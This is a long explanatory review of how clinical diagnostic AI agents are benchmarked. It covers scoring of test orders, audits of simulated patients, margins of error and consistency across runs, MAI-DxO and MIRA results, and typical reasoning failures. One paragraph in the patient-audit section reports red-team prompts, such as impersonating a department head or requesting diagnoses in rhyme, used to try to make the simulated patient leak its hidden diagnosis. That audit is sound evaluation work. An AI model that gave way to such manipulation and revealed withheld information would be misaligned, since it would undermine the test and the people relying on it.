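For MIRA, the researchers compared the agent's orders with the tests in each patient's hospital record. The simplest measure is coverage, the share of recorded tests that the agent also ordered. If the record contains 10 tests and the agent orders 8 of them plus 4 others, coverage is 80%. The 4 extra tests don't affect coverage, so an agent could reach 100% by ordering every available test.

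The Tversky index takes extra tests into account:

similarity = shared / (shared + *α* × missed + *β* × extra)

where *α* is the penalty for each missed test and *β* the penalty for each extra one. The Tversky distance is 1 minus the similarity. The index is asymmetric when the two weights differ. With a weight of 1 for a miss and 0.2 for an extra, the agent in the example scores 8 / (8 + 2 + 0.8), or 0.74, a distance of 0.26.

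The choice of weights can determine which agent scores higher. The table compares this agent with one that orders only five tests, all of them on record.

| Weight of a miss | Weight of an extra | Agent ordering 12 tests | Agent ordering 5 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

Ferber and colleagues penalized extra procedures, such as operations, twice as heavily as missed ones. They added this penalty after a referee objected that the original scoring did not count needless procedures against the agent. The weighting makes sense for operations, but for blood tests it is easier to defend penalizing missed tests more heavily than extra ones. Zhou and colleagues, for example, in effect did not penalize extra tests.

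Even with well-chosen weights, all tests of one kind count as equally important. Suppose the breathless woman's record holds nine routine blood values and the CT scan that found her clot. With a weight of 1 for a miss, an agent that orders the nine blood values but omits the scan scores 0.90. An agent that orders only the scan finds the clot but scores 0.10, so a reader who saw only the scores would choose the wrong agent.

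It helps to report each type of test separately, because MIRA and the board-certified doctors it was compared with differed in opposite ways on blood tests and imaging. In the typical case, the doctors missed seven more of the recorded blood values than MIRA did, but MIRA ordered more blood values that weren't on record, with a median rate of 13% against the doctors' 9%. For imaging, according to Ferber and colleagues, MIRA ordered fewer extra scans than the doctors in 130 of 311 cases and more in only 22, but it missed recorded scans somewhat more often.

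One referee objected to the high coverage of blood tests, arguing that an agent that gains accuracy by ordering more tests is merely expensive. The researchers replied that an extra blood value costs little and does little direct harm, and that MIRA still requested only about half of the values on record. The point about cost is reasonable, but the comparison with the record is weaker evidence of restraint, because hospitals measure many of those values automatically as part of a panel, whether or not the patient needs them.

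This is one reason why the historical work-up is not the only right one. Doctors may also have acted on something they noticed at the bedside and never wrote down. Some of the records date from 2008, and practice has changed since then. Another referee pointed out that the recorded care may not have been ideal. If the agent replaces a recorded test with a better one, the Tversky index still counts one missed test and one extra test.

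Ferber and colleagues partly addressed this by having ten doctors work through 311 of the cases with the same simulated patient and tools. This shows what other doctors would order under the same constraints, but not whether those orders were necessary. Several doctors could judge that more directly by reading each trajectory and marking every test as essential, reasonable or unnecessary, given what the agent knew at that point. That takes much more work than comparing two lists.

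Harm should be measured separately, since neither price nor overlap with the record captures it. One source of harm is radiation. Ferber and colleagues report that MIRA never ordered two CT scans of the same region for any of its 574 patients. This rules out one kind of waste but doesn't show that the first scan was justified. A benchmark could also count missed emergencies separately from less dangerous errors.

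### Checking the simulated patient

A good score means little if the simulated patient reveals the diagnosis or gives inconsistent answers, so Ferber and colleagues audited the language model that plays MIRA's patients.

To test the patient model's consistency, researchers reworded questions from the recorded conversations and put them to a fresh copy of the model, with the same conversation up to that point. A physician compared 622 pairs of answers and found that in 99.4% of them, both answers could be true of the same patient. To test faithfulness, the physician compared the answers with the written history of the illness. Of the answers that contained anything to check, 99.3% of those to the original questions and 99.1% of those to the reworded questions were consistent with the history.

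The audit for leaks covered 933 conversations, one by MIRA and two by doctors for each of the 311 cases. The simulated patient never revealed the diagnosis prematurely. In 31 conversations (3.3%) it mentioned results from before the visit, which Ferber and colleagues counted separately because a real patient might know them too. This was most common with pancreatic cancer, where patients often arrive after tests elsewhere. They also tried 11 manipulative prompts on 80 cases. In one they posed as the head of department, and in another they asked for the possible diseases in a rhyme. None of the 880 replies leaked the diagnosis.

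The 99% faithfulness figure means that the simulated patient rarely contradicts the record, but it doesn't measure how often the patient's denials are true. The simulated patient automatically denies any symptom that isn't in the record. Under the grading instructions, these denials count as consistent with the record, even though the real patient may have had those symptoms.

A referee also worried that the simulated patient was a "perfect historian", because its history comes from a tidy account that a doctor wrote afterwards. In response, Ferber and colleagues split the patient's side of 80 conversations into 1,344 short statements. Generally, fewer than half were relevant to the diagnosis, and for most diseases the relevant ones were spread through the conversation. This shows that the agent has to pick out what matters, but not that real patients talk this way. The researchers found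 no accepted measure of how coherent real emergency patients are, so they couldn't compare the simulated patients with them.

### How far chance can move a score

A benchmark is a sample of cases, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. If an agent diagnoses a share *p* of *n* independent cases correctly, the usual 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

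An accuracy of 87.8% on 311 cases, the number in the MIRA comparison, has a margin of error of about 3.6 percentage points. An accuracy of 80% on 56 cases has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the true figure could plausibly be as low as 70% or as high as 90%.

SDBench's hidden test set has 56 cases from 2024 and 2025. Nori and colleagues chose the most recent cases partly because many were published after the models' training data ended, so the models were less likely to have memorised them. Using only recent cases lowers the risk of memorisation but leaves fewer cases, which widens the margin of error. That margin does not account for any memorisation that remains. MIRA's researchers acknowledge that GPT-4o's training data could have included MIMIC-IV, though they think this unlikely because access requires registration. They suggest treating MIRA's results as a possible upper limit.

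When two contestants diagnose the same cases, it is more informative to look at the cases that only one of them got right. According to Ferber and colleagues, only MIRA was right in 48 cases and only the board-certified doctor in 18. If the two were equally good, each of these 66 cases would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 3 times in 10,000. The same test is far less conclusive for single diseases. In appendicitis, the split was five to none in MIRA's favour, and chance alone would produce a five-to-none split in either direction about 6% of the time.

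A perfect score on a small sample can also be misleading. In a separate test of whether patients needed to stay in hospital, MIRA admitted all 20 of the patients with a pulmonary embolism who needed admission. The 95% interval extends down to 83%, so the agent could be sending home about one such patient in six. The interval also assumes that the 20 patients are unrelated, but the researchers wrote four variants of each of ten original cases, so the test provides less evidence than 20 unrelated patients would.

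### Whether repeated runs agree

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same agent can order different tests for the same patient on different days. Average accuracy doesn't reveal this. Suppose a steady agent always solves the same 80 of 100 cases and never solves the other 20, while an erratic one has an 80% chance of solving each case on each run. Both average 80%, but over three runs the erratic agent solves only about 51 cases every time, about 48 in some runs but not others, and about one never.

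*Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), a study of how reliably clinical agents repeat their actions, makes the same distinction, concluding that one run shows whether an agent was right but not whether it is consistent. When researchers reran 80 of MIRA's cases with the simulated patient acting anxious, accuracy fell by only about one percentage point, but four diagnoses changed from right to wrong and three from wrong to right. This shows how changes can cancel out in an average, although it doesn't measure pure randomness because the patient's manner differed between the two runs.

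*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) measured repeated runs directly, although its agents looked for the causes of software faults, not diseases. If *s<sub>i</sub><sup>p</sup>* is 1 when the agent solves case *i* in run *p* and 0 when it fails, then

*A* = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> max<sub>*p*</sub> *s<sub>i</sub><sup>p</sup>*

*U* = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (max<sub>*p*</sub> *s<sub>i</sub><sup>p</sup>* − min<sub>*p*</sub> *s<sub>i</sub><sup>p</sup>*)

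Here *A* is the share of the *N* cases that the agent solves at least once, and *U* is the share it solves in some runs but not all, so *A* − *U* is the share it solves every time. With three runs, *U* was 32 to 36% for the weaker of two language models and 7 to 8% for the stronger one, while *A* differed by only 2 to 7 percentage points between the two. The stronger model's main advantage was reliability on cases the weaker one could sometimes solve.

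Three runs of one agent on the weaker model scored 62%, 69% and 76%, so a developer who ran it only once could easily have ranked it above or below a rival by chance. The figures may not carry over to medicine, but a diagnostic benchmark that reports a single run could produce the same kind of ranking error.

Repeated runs also show which errors a majority vote can fix. If the erratic agent's mistakes are independent, taking the majority answer from three runs would raise its accuracy from 80% to about 90%, while the steady agent would gain nothing. In a hospital, this works only for decisions based on the same findings, such as which test to order next, because nobody can repeat a whole work-up three times on one patient.

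Two runs can reach the same diagnosis through very different tests, so it helps to compare the tests too. The Tversky index can measure their overlap, with both weights set to 1 because neither run is the reference. If one run orders 10 tests and another orders 12, with 8 in common, the similarity is 8/14, or 0.57. For the breathless woman, the runs could differ in whether she gets a CT scan.

Some of the variation may come from the simulation. A gatekeeper that invents missing results could give a normal value in one run and an abnormal one in the next, and the agent would be right to respond differently. Researchers can separate the agent's variation from the simulation's by fixing every result in advance and rerunning only the agent.

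## How accurate and how economical are these agents in simulated cases?

In the two best-known simulated tests, diagnostic agents diagnose roughly 80 to 90% of cases correctly, which is better than the doctors who took part. The size of the gap depends on the doctors, the cases and what the doctors could look up. Most of the accuracy comes from the language model, while the software around it has done more to reduce the cost of the work-up.

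### Microsoft's results in 2025

With only a short prompt, OpenAI's o3 model diagnosed 78.6% of the 304 NEJM cases correctly, at an average cost of $7,850 per case. Nori and colleagues also used o3 to run MAI-DxO, their panel of simulated doctors. With a budget, the panel diagnosed 79.9% of cases correctly at an average cost of $2,396. The version that combines several panels raised accuracy to 85.5% and the average cost to $7,184.

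Plain o3 solved 239 cases, the budgeted panel 243 and the combined panels 260. The budgeted panel's four-case lead over o3 could easily be chance, but the panel cost less than a third as much. The combined panels' 21-case lead over o3 is too large to attribute to chance, according to the researchers' statistical test. But their cost doesn't reflect the burden on a real patient, who would have to undergo every test that any of the panels ordered, including any biopsies.

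Health economists often compare two options by the cost of each extra success:

extra cost per extra correct diagnosis = (*C*<sub>2</sub> − *C*<sub>1</sub>) / (*A*<sub>2</sub> − *A*<sub>1</sub>)

where *C* is the average cost per patient and *A* the accuracy of each option. The combined panels cost $4,788 more per patient than the budgeted panel and solve 5.6 more cases in every 100, so each extra correct diagnosis costs about $85,500. That may be a good use of money if the disease is a curable infection, but a poor one if it has no treatment. A hospital could save most of the money by using the extra panels only when the budgeted one is unsure, provided the panel's stated confidence is reliable.

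Low spending can come with many missed diagnoses. OpenAI's older GPT-4o, given the same short prompt as o3, cost $2,745 per case and diagnosed 49.3% of cases correctly. The budgeted panel cost less and got about 30 more diagnoses right in every 100 cases. Nori and colleagues call such low spending a false economy. Weaker models considered fewer diseases, so they never ordered the tests that would have checked for the right one.

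The prices leave out costs such as scanner maintenance, doctors' time writing reports and patients' travel, so a hospital couldn't use them to work out what it would save.

### The 21 doctors

To compare the agents with doctors, Nori and colleagues recruited 21 physicians in the US and the UK with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They typed questions and orders into a chat window connected to the same gatekeeper, with no limit on time or tests. On average, they spent 11.8 minutes on a case, asked 6.6 questions and ordered 7.2 tests. The average work-up cost $2,963, and 19.9% of their 764 diagnoses were correct. The most accurate doctor reached 41%, which was below GPT-4o.

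The journal picks these cases because they are hard, so the doctors' error rate of four in five doesn't show how often general doctors are wrong in their normal work. The doctors also had to commit to one final answer, whereas in practice they could refer the patient to a specialist or schedule another visit.

The researchers barred the doctors from using search engines, language models and other online medical sources. The published cases are online, so a search could have revealed the diagnosis, and some search engines add AI-written summaries that might give hints. The precaution was reasonable, but it put the doctors at a disadvantage, since they would normally look up an unfamiliar disease or ask a colleague.

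A more serious objection is that the doctors were generalists working on specialist cases. A primary care doctor who suspects cancer, for example, refers the patient to an oncologist, who arranges the advanced tests. The doctors' low score therefore partly reflects work that isn't normally their job. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that no single doctor could master the full range of such cases, and ask whether AI should be compared with individual doctors or with a whole hospital team. The team seems the better comparison for a hospital that has one, while the individual doctor is closer to the real alternative for a remote clinic without specialists.

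The doctors may also have rushed. The researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible, and each completed 36 on average, which took about seven hours. Doctors who spent more on tests tended to be more accurate, so some of the wrong answers may have come from stopping early.

The doctors also saw only the 56 most recent cases, while the main figures for the agents cover all 304. MAI-DxO running on o3 did slightly better on those 56 cases than on all 304, with 83.9% correct, so this difference doesn't inflate the agents' lead in accuracy. But it complicates the claim that MAI-DxO costs 20% less than physicians, which compares the budgeted panel's average cost over 304 cases with the doctors' average over 56.

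The agents could also order several tests at once, while the doctors made one request at a time. Under the same restriction on the 56 cases, MAI-DxO's accuracy stayed at 83.9% and its average cost fell from $5,084 to $3,991. One likely reason is that a result sometimes makes the next test unnecessary. This was still about a third more than the doctors spent. MAI-DxO was cheaper than these doctors only when it had a tight budget.

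### How much comes from the model

In the 2025 figures, the budgeted panel scored 60 points more than the doctors. GPT-4o with a short prompt scored 29 points more than the doctors, replacing GPT-4o with o3 added another 29, and putting o3 inside the budgeted panel added about one. This breakdown is approximate because the doctors worked on a subset of the cases.

The panel without a budget raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across models from several companies, although the researchers had developed it mainly with GPT-4.1. The gain for o3 was much smaller, so a hospital choosing a diagnostic agent should consider which model it runs on before the number of simulated doctors.

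### The version in *Science*

The journal *Science* published a newer version of the study on October 22, 2026. It again used 304 NEJM cases, and this time the researchers also tested doctors who could consult textbooks and online references. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO was right in 83% of cases, while doctors were right in 36% with these references and 22% without them.

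MAI-DxO was four times as accurate as the doctors in the preprint but 2.3 times as accurate in the later comparison, mainly because the doctors could now look things up. Allowing this makes the test fairer but brings back the risk that a doctor finds the published case online. If any did, the doctors' 36% accuracy overstates how much ordinary references help. The comparison still left out the specialists and hospital teams who usually handle such cases.

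The models changed too. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Microsoft tested MAI-DxO with models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek, and that OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 did best. According to the report, the study's own data show that much of the improvement came from stronger base models and that Microsoft's panel added a further gain. The report doesn't quantify either share, but the pattern matches the 2025 results.

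Newer models have not scored much higher. The 83% is close to the 81.9% that a single panel without a budget achieved with o3 in 2025, and below the 85.5% that the combined panels achieved. The set-ups may differ, so the lower score isn't evidence of a decline. Some answers marked wrong may also have been correct, since the benchmark's LLM judge sometimes rejected answers that physicians accepted.

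Reports disagree about the baseline for MAI-DxO's savings. EconoTimes describes a cheaper version that was right in 81% of the NEJM cases for less than half the cost of "comparison systems". 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, likewise says it cost a third to a half as much as existing systems. IT之家 gives the same fraction relative to doctors. The comparison with other systems fits the preprint better, since the budgeted panel there cost 31% as much as plain o3 but 81% as much as the doctors. Lapid (2026), in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, reports only that the work-ups cost less than the doctors' did.

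Microsoft plans to give outside researchers SDBench's evaluation code and its method for estimating costs, 박 reports. Those researchers could then rerun the comparison with different prices or a different judge, which may settle such questions.

### More ordinary emergencies

The *Science* study also included more typical cases from MIMIC-IV-ED, the emergency department part of the Boston archive. MAI-DxO was right in 80% of them and the doctors in 47%, which partly answers the objection that the NEJM cases are rare. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) reports that the gains from the panel itself were limited on the emergency cases. This may be because the base model already knows which tests to order for common complaints, so a debate adds little.

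MIRA also diagnosed emergency patients from Boston. Ferber and colleagues report that it was right in 88.9% of 574 cases. On the 311 cases that board-certified doctors also worked through, MIRA was right in 87.8% and the doctors in 78.1%.

Only MIRA was right in 48 of the 311 cases, and only the doctors were right in 18. The earlier results imply that both were right in 225 cases and both were wrong in 20. Someone who could always pick the better of the two answers would therefore diagnose 291 patients correctly, or 94%. Nobody can pick perfectly, but a doctor and an agent working separately would often catch each other's mistakes. However, a doctor who sees the agent's answer first may no longer make an independent judgment.

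MIRA ordered more blood tests than the doctors but no more imaging, so extra scans don't explain its higher accuracy. The additional blood results may have helped, and the study can't separate their effect from that of better reasoning. The comparison also doesn't include the cost of the complete work-ups, so it is unknown whether MIRA was more economical than MAI-DxO.

The doctors' results show how much the choice of cases matters. They were right in 47% of Microsoft's Boston cases and 78.1% of MIRA's, although both sets came from patients at the same hospital. MIRA's benchmark covers only eight diagnoses, including pneumonia, appendicitis and pancreatic cancer, and the researchers removed patients whose records were incomplete or whose diseases became apparent only later. Removing these patients makes the grading fairer, but it also makes the task easier. Different doctors and grading rules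 may also have contributed to the gap.

The benchmark also covers only eight diagnoses, so it doesn't measure how well MIRA would handle patients with other conditions. If those eight diseases accounted for a tenth of an emergency department's patients, and MIRA diagnosed them as accurately as it did in the benchmark, its accuracy across the whole department could still be anywhere from 9% to 99%, depending on how it did with the other nine-tenths.

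Schwethelm and colleagues found that extra reasoning improved one model's results on *MIMIC-Note-Extract*, the benchmark of 10,000 Boston cases, but made another's worse. Developers therefore have to test each model separately, because the slowest and most expensive setting may not be the most accurate.

The table brings together the main results. A dash means that the study had no such comparison or that no comparable figure is available.

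| Agent and cases | Agent correct | Doctors correct | Cost or tests | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain o3, 304 NEJM cases (2025) | 78.6% | 19.9%, without references | $7,850; doctors $2,963 | Doctors saw only 56 of the cases |
| MAI-DxO with a budget, same cases (2025) | 79.9% | 19.9%, without references | $2,396; doctors $2,963 | Generalists worked on specialist cases |
| MAI-DxO with combined panels, same cases (2025) | 85.5% | 19.9%, without references | $7,184; doctors $2,963 | The patient would undergo every panel's tests |
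| MAI-DxO, 304 NEJM cases (*Science*, 2026) | 83% | 36% with references, 22% without | A cheaper version scored 81% | No specialists or hospital teams |
| MAI-DxO, emergency cases (*Science*, 2026) | 80% | 47% | – | Small gain from the panel itself |
| MIRA, 574 emergency cases (2026) | 88.9% | – | – | Only eight diagnoses |
| MIRA, 311 of those cases (2026) | 87.8% | 78.1% | More blood tests than the doctors, fewer extra scans | Only eight diagnoses |

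### Could the models have memorised the cases?

The NEJM cases are behind a paywall, but some may be in the models' training data. A model that had read a case could name the disease without the work-up. Nori and colleagues therefore hid the 56 newest cases from their developers until they had settled the design. Most of those cases were published after the models' training data ended. If memorisation explained the high scores, accuracy should have dropped on these cases, but it didn't.

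That is good evidence against a large effect, but 56 cases are too few to rule out a gain of a few points on the older cases. The check also goes out of date, because a case published in June 2025 is new to a model whose training data ended in 2024 but perhaps not to one trained a year later. The same hidden cases may therefore be a weaker check for the newer models in the *Science* study.

Nori and colleagues also ran MAI-DxO on one case on the day the journal published it, June 26, 2025. The patient was a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling. The published record of the run shows which of the gatekeeper's answers came from the case and which the gatekeeper made up, but the agent couldn't see these labels.

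The panel asked 15 questions before ordering any tests, and the gatekeeper made up nine of the answers. When the panel asked about recent scans, the gatekeeper gave real, detailed findings from an abdominal CT, an abdominal MRI and a chest CT. Asking about earlier scans is good practice, but in this benchmark it also gave the panel three sets of results for the price of the visit.

The panel first suspected IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder that can cause tissue to thicken around organs. It ordered a blood test for the antibody IgG4, and the gatekeeper made up a normal value. Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder in which certain immune cells build up in the body's tissues, then moved from second place to first. The panel next ordered a biopsy and X-rays of the leg bones, and the gatekeeper made up results for both that were typical of Erdheim-Chester disease.

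The model could not have memorised a case published that day. But the gatekeeper had been given the diagnosis when it invented the results that most clearly supported it. A real biopsy might have shown the same cells, missed them or been hard to interpret. One case can't show how often this happens.

### Patients with nothing seriously wrong

None of the accuracy figures in the table shows how often an agent would diagnose a serious disease in someone who doesn't have one. The NEJM set has no healthy patients. The *Science* study's emergency cases are more typical, but an accuracy of 80% doesn't show how many of the errors were false alarms.

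Suppose 1,000 people see a doctor about tiredness and aching joints, and 20 of them have a serious rare disease. An agent that finds 83% of these cases will detect about 17. If it also wrongly diagnoses a serious disease in 2% of the other 980 people, it will raise about 20 false alarms, and nearly half of its diagnoses of serious disease will be right. If a second agent detects the same number of cases but wrongly diagnoses 10% of the 980, it will raise 98 false alarms, and only about one in seven of its diagnoses of serious disease will be right. Both agents would get the same score on a benchmark where everyone is seriously ill.

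The NEJM cases may encourage this mistake. The opening summary for the woman with breathlessness mentioned thickened tissue around her heart and blood vessels, and ended with the statement that a diagnosis had been made. An agent that has learned to expect a rare disease will do well on such cases. In an ordinary clinic, the same habit could lead it to order a biopsy for a patient who only needed a follow-up visit in two weeks.

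## Where in the work-up do agents go wrong?

An agent that orders a needless biopsy has usually gone wrong several steps earlier, for example by never asking a question that would have made the rare disease unlikely. Accuracy figures don't identify the step where it went wrong, so researchers have to read trajectories or count particular kinds of error. In some studies, the model orders its own tests and can fail at any step. In others, the researchers provide the findings in stages and ask for a diagnosis along the way. A staged study measures how well a model reasons from partial information, but not whether it would have asked for the right information.

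### The open models of 2024

*Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) was one of the first large studies to let models choose their own tests. It used records from the MIMIC-IV archive for 2,400 patients with abdominal pain, each of whom had appendicitis, pancreatitis, diverticulitis or cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder). The archive's rules prohibited sending the records to commercial services, so the researchers used three models built on Meta's Llama 2 that they could run themselves.

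The models diagnosed an average of 59 to 68% of patients correctly when given every finding, but 46 to 55% when they had to request the findings. Four hospital doctors, given all the findings for 80 of the patients, averaged about 89%.

Llama 2 Chat, OASST and WizardLM made mistakes at nearly every step. WizardLM did not ask for a physical examination in 36% of cases. OASST was the most thorough of the three at ordering blood tests, yet it left out the pancreatic enzymes for 44% of the patients with pancreatitis. All three called tools that did not exist, about once every two to five patients. They also misread simple numbers. When Llama 2 Chat was given each blood value with its normal range and had to label it low, normal or high, it recognised only 27% of the low values and 50% of the high ones.

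The order of the findings also affected accuracy. When Hager and colleagues rearranged the examination, blood tests and imaging without changing their content, Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis varied by up to 18 percentage points. Its accuracy on the same disease rose by 22 points when it was given only the history and blood tests instead of all the information.

Later models rarely invent tools, and they read laboratory values better. They still skip examinations, leave out tests and settle on a diagnosis too early. Their sensitivity to the order of findings is less clear, because the later studies below did not retest it.

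### A question never asked

If an agent never asks the breathless woman about travel or her legs, its trajectory still looks like a series of sensible questions. Only a reader who already has the missing questions in mind will notice the gap.

*AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2026) measured such gaps by turning medical exam questions into simulated consultations. The model had 20 turns to question a patient and request test results. Accuracy could fall to less than a tenth of its level on the same questions in written form. Among the models tested, which are now old, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with 62% correct, while Llama 2 got 4.5%. Unlike the consultations, the written questions list possible answers, so part of the drop has nothing to do with gathering information.

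The researchers then checked by hand how many of the relevant facts GPT-4 had obtained. It obtained an average of 67% overall, 72% in the cases it diagnosed correctly and 63% in those it got wrong. Missing facts probably contributed to the errors, but the difference is modest, and GPT-4 often reached the right answer with more than a quarter of the facts missing.

VivaBench, the benchmark from *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, also lets the model choose what information to gather. The agent interviews and examines a simulated patient, gives a provisional diagnosis and then orders tests. Once it has ordered a test, it can't question or examine the patient again. The benchmark has 934 cases drawn from published reports. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the six models tested, put the right diagnosis first in 35% of them, compared with 69%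 when it received all the information at the start.

That gap comes partly from the scoring, because a correct diagnosis in the interactive version counted only if the agent had also ordered a test that supported it. Under a more lenient definition of a correct diagnosis, which kept this rule, Gemini scored 75% when it had to ask and 93% when it did not. All six models did worse under either definition when they had to ask, so the direction of the gap is more certain than its size.

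Skipped examinations are easier to count than unasked questions. *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on Hager's patients. On 1,190 test cases, GPT-4o working alone skipped the physical examination half the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about a quarter of the time.

OpenAI's o3-mini was the extreme case, examining only 2% of the patients when it worked alone. It ordered almost no tests and diagnosed patients from their history, and it was right 63% of the time. When the researchers split the job among three copies of o3-mini, one of which only had to collect information, the copies examined 81% of the patients and were right 77% of the time. The model was the same, so its failure to examine patients can't have come only from a lack of medical knowledge. Developers who find a similar omission should try changing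 the instructions before changing the model.

### A wrong or malformed order

In one VivaBench case, a 63-year-old man had a drooping face and a blood pressure of 212/123. The agent correctly suspected a brainstem stroke and wrote that an MRI would be ideal, but it ordered only a plain CT scan, which detects about 41% of strokes in that part of the brain. When the scan showed no new stroke, the agent changed its leading diagnosis to a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of blood flow that causes no lasting damage, and never ordered the MRI.

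A plain CT is a normal first scan for a suspected stroke. The mistake was to rely so heavily on a negative result from an insensitive test. The agent had put the probability of a brainstem stroke at 70%. If the CT never gives a false alarm, a negative result should lower that to

(0.59 × 0.70) / (0.59 × 0.70 + 0.30) = 58%

so a stroke was still more likely than not. Nothing about the order itself looks wrong in the record. A reviewer has to notice that the agent named a better test in its thought and did not order it.

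A language model sorted agents' failures on VivaBench by cause. It attributed 90 of 738 (12%) to inadequate tests, 348 (47%) to a poor choice of hypothesis and 291 (39%) to stopping too early. These figures are rough because each failure has only one label, even though a case can contain several kinds of error, as the stroke case does.

Invalid orders are the easiest errors to count because each one produces an error message. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) describes OncoRounds, a test of 32 models on 20 difficult blood cancer cases. The test divided each case into three rounds, from the first clinic visit to the planning of long-term treatment, and within a round the model saw only what it requested, one item at a time. Of all requests, 17% were invalid, another 9% were close enough for the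 program to point to a similar item, and 15% were for results that were not due until a later round. Asking early for a result that will matter later isn't really a mistake, so 17% is a fairer error rate than a total that includes those early requests. The program cancelled some runs after too many wrong requests.

### A result misread

The agent also misread findings in the stroke trajectory. The examination found reduced sensation in the man's left arm and leg and normal coordination. In its next thought, the agent wrote that the limbs had no sensory loss and that coordination was impaired on the left, and it added a severe headache that the patient had never mentioned. Later, a blood test showed an HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar) of 6.8%, which is in the diabetic range, but the agent called the blood results unremarkable. It closed the case while another blood test was still pending.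 A reviewer can find all of these errors by comparing each thought with the observation before it, but few people would have time to do that for every patient.

Language models sometimes misread laboratory values. In Bedi and colleagues' study, eight models working alone correctly labelled between 72% and 85% of values as low, normal or high. Normal ranges differ between hospitals, so a few of the labels counted as wrong may have been reasonable. Ordinary software can compare a number with a range perfectly, so there is little reason to leave this job to a language model. The software could mark each abnormal value before the agent reads it. Hager and colleagues removed the normal values altogether, which generally improved the older models' diagnoses.

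An agent may also reason from a finding that nobody gave it. In *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks*, Liu, Carrero and colleagues (2026) read the reasoning on 214 AgentClinic cases by OpenManus, a general-purpose agent running on Meta's Llama-4. They counted every time it assumed an answer the patient hadn't given or a test value it hadn't requested. It did this in 97% of cases, 3.4 times per case on average. A filter stopped most of these assumptions from entering the conversation as facts, but at least one got through in 70% of cases. With medical instructions and more encouragement to use tools, that share fell to 36%.

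Diagnoses were not significantly less accurate in cases where an invented finding went uncaught. Liu and colleagues suggest that the false finding may have prompted the agent to gather more information. How often agents invent information varies greatly between systems, and in OncoRounds it was rare in the written reasoning of 17 models.

### A hypothesis kept against the evidence

In another VivaBench trajectory, a four-week-old girl was feeding poorly and had trouble breathing. The agent's first question was already about heart failure. The examination showed no murmur or enlarged liver, and the ECG and a blood marker of heart strain were normal. An ultrasound of the heart would have been the most useful test, but the simulator had no result for it. The agent's confidence in heart failure still rose from 70% to 90%. Its summary did not mention infection or a white cell count that had doubled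 in two days.

This pattern is detectable if the agent has to state its confidence as it works, because its stated confidence rises after findings that should lower it. The pattern also seems common, since the six models tested in VivaBench tended to grow more confident in any diagnosis they kept, whether or not it was right.

OncoRounds gives the best estimate of how often agents fail to correct an early error. The first-round diagnosis was wrong or incomplete in 323 runs, and in 212 of those (66%) the final diagnosis was too. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected seven of its eight early errors, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14.

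The 66% is probably an upper limit for anchoring, because the final round required a more precise answer. Of the 307 runs that began with a correct diagnosis, 156 (51%) ended with one that was wrong or incomplete. In most of these, the model still named the right cancer but left out detail that the final round required, such as the genetic subtype of acute myeloid leukaemia. Some of the 212 persistent errors must also be omissions of this kind.

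An early error is harder to correct if the agent never lists alternative diagnoses. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 21 models list them. The models read 29 cases step by step and answered questions about possible diagnoses, suitable tests, the final diagnosis and treatment, but they never ordered a test. Failure rates often exceeded 80% for the differential diagnosis. They were below 40% for the final diagnosis, according to HealthDay (2026).

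These rates exaggerate the gap between differential and final diagnosis, because an answer counted as a failure unless it included every correct option and no incorrect one. A model that judges each of ten candidate diseases correctly 85% of the time will get all ten right only about 20% of the time (0.85<sup>10</sup>), a failure rate of about 80%. Average accuracy was about 21 percentage points lower for differential diagnosis than for final diagnosis. The researchers also left optional reasoning settings off, which may have lowered some models' scores.

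Still, the weakness is probably real, since a very different study also found it. In OncoRounds, where models requested their own findings, all 32 models were weakest at weighing alternative diagnoses, averaging 44% on this skill and 67% on the diagnosis itself. A diagnostic agent uses its list of alternatives to choose tests, so it may never test for a disease missing from the list. A poor list may do little damage when a chatbot reads a finished case.

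### A diagnosis named too soon

In one VivaBench case, a 28-year-old man had sudden, severe pain in his upper abdomen. The agent put the probability of pancreatitis at 70% and of an ulcer at 20%. It wrote that he needed an abdominal ultrasound but ordered blood tests first. When these showed very high pancreatic enzymes, the agent immediately diagnosed pancreatitis with 100% confidence. It never ordered the ultrasound or looked for an ulcer. The man did have pancreatitis, but the cause was an ulcer that had narrowed his bowel and blocked the outlet of the pancreas.

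Doctors call this search satisficing, which means finding one explanation and not looking for others. The signs in the trajectory are an unfinished plan, or a disease that the agent drops from its list although no result has made it less likely. Many benchmarks would reward this agent because "pancreatitis" is most of the right answer, even though the patient would leave hospital with an untreated ulcer.

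In OncoRounds, the models requested about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds and 26% in the last. The average number of requests fell from 7.5 to 1.8. The last round contained the genetic results that determine a patient's treatment, yet several models asked for just one or two items before answering. Models that requested more of the available information tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.69). This doesn't prove that asking for more would have helped the others, because a better model may simply do both well.

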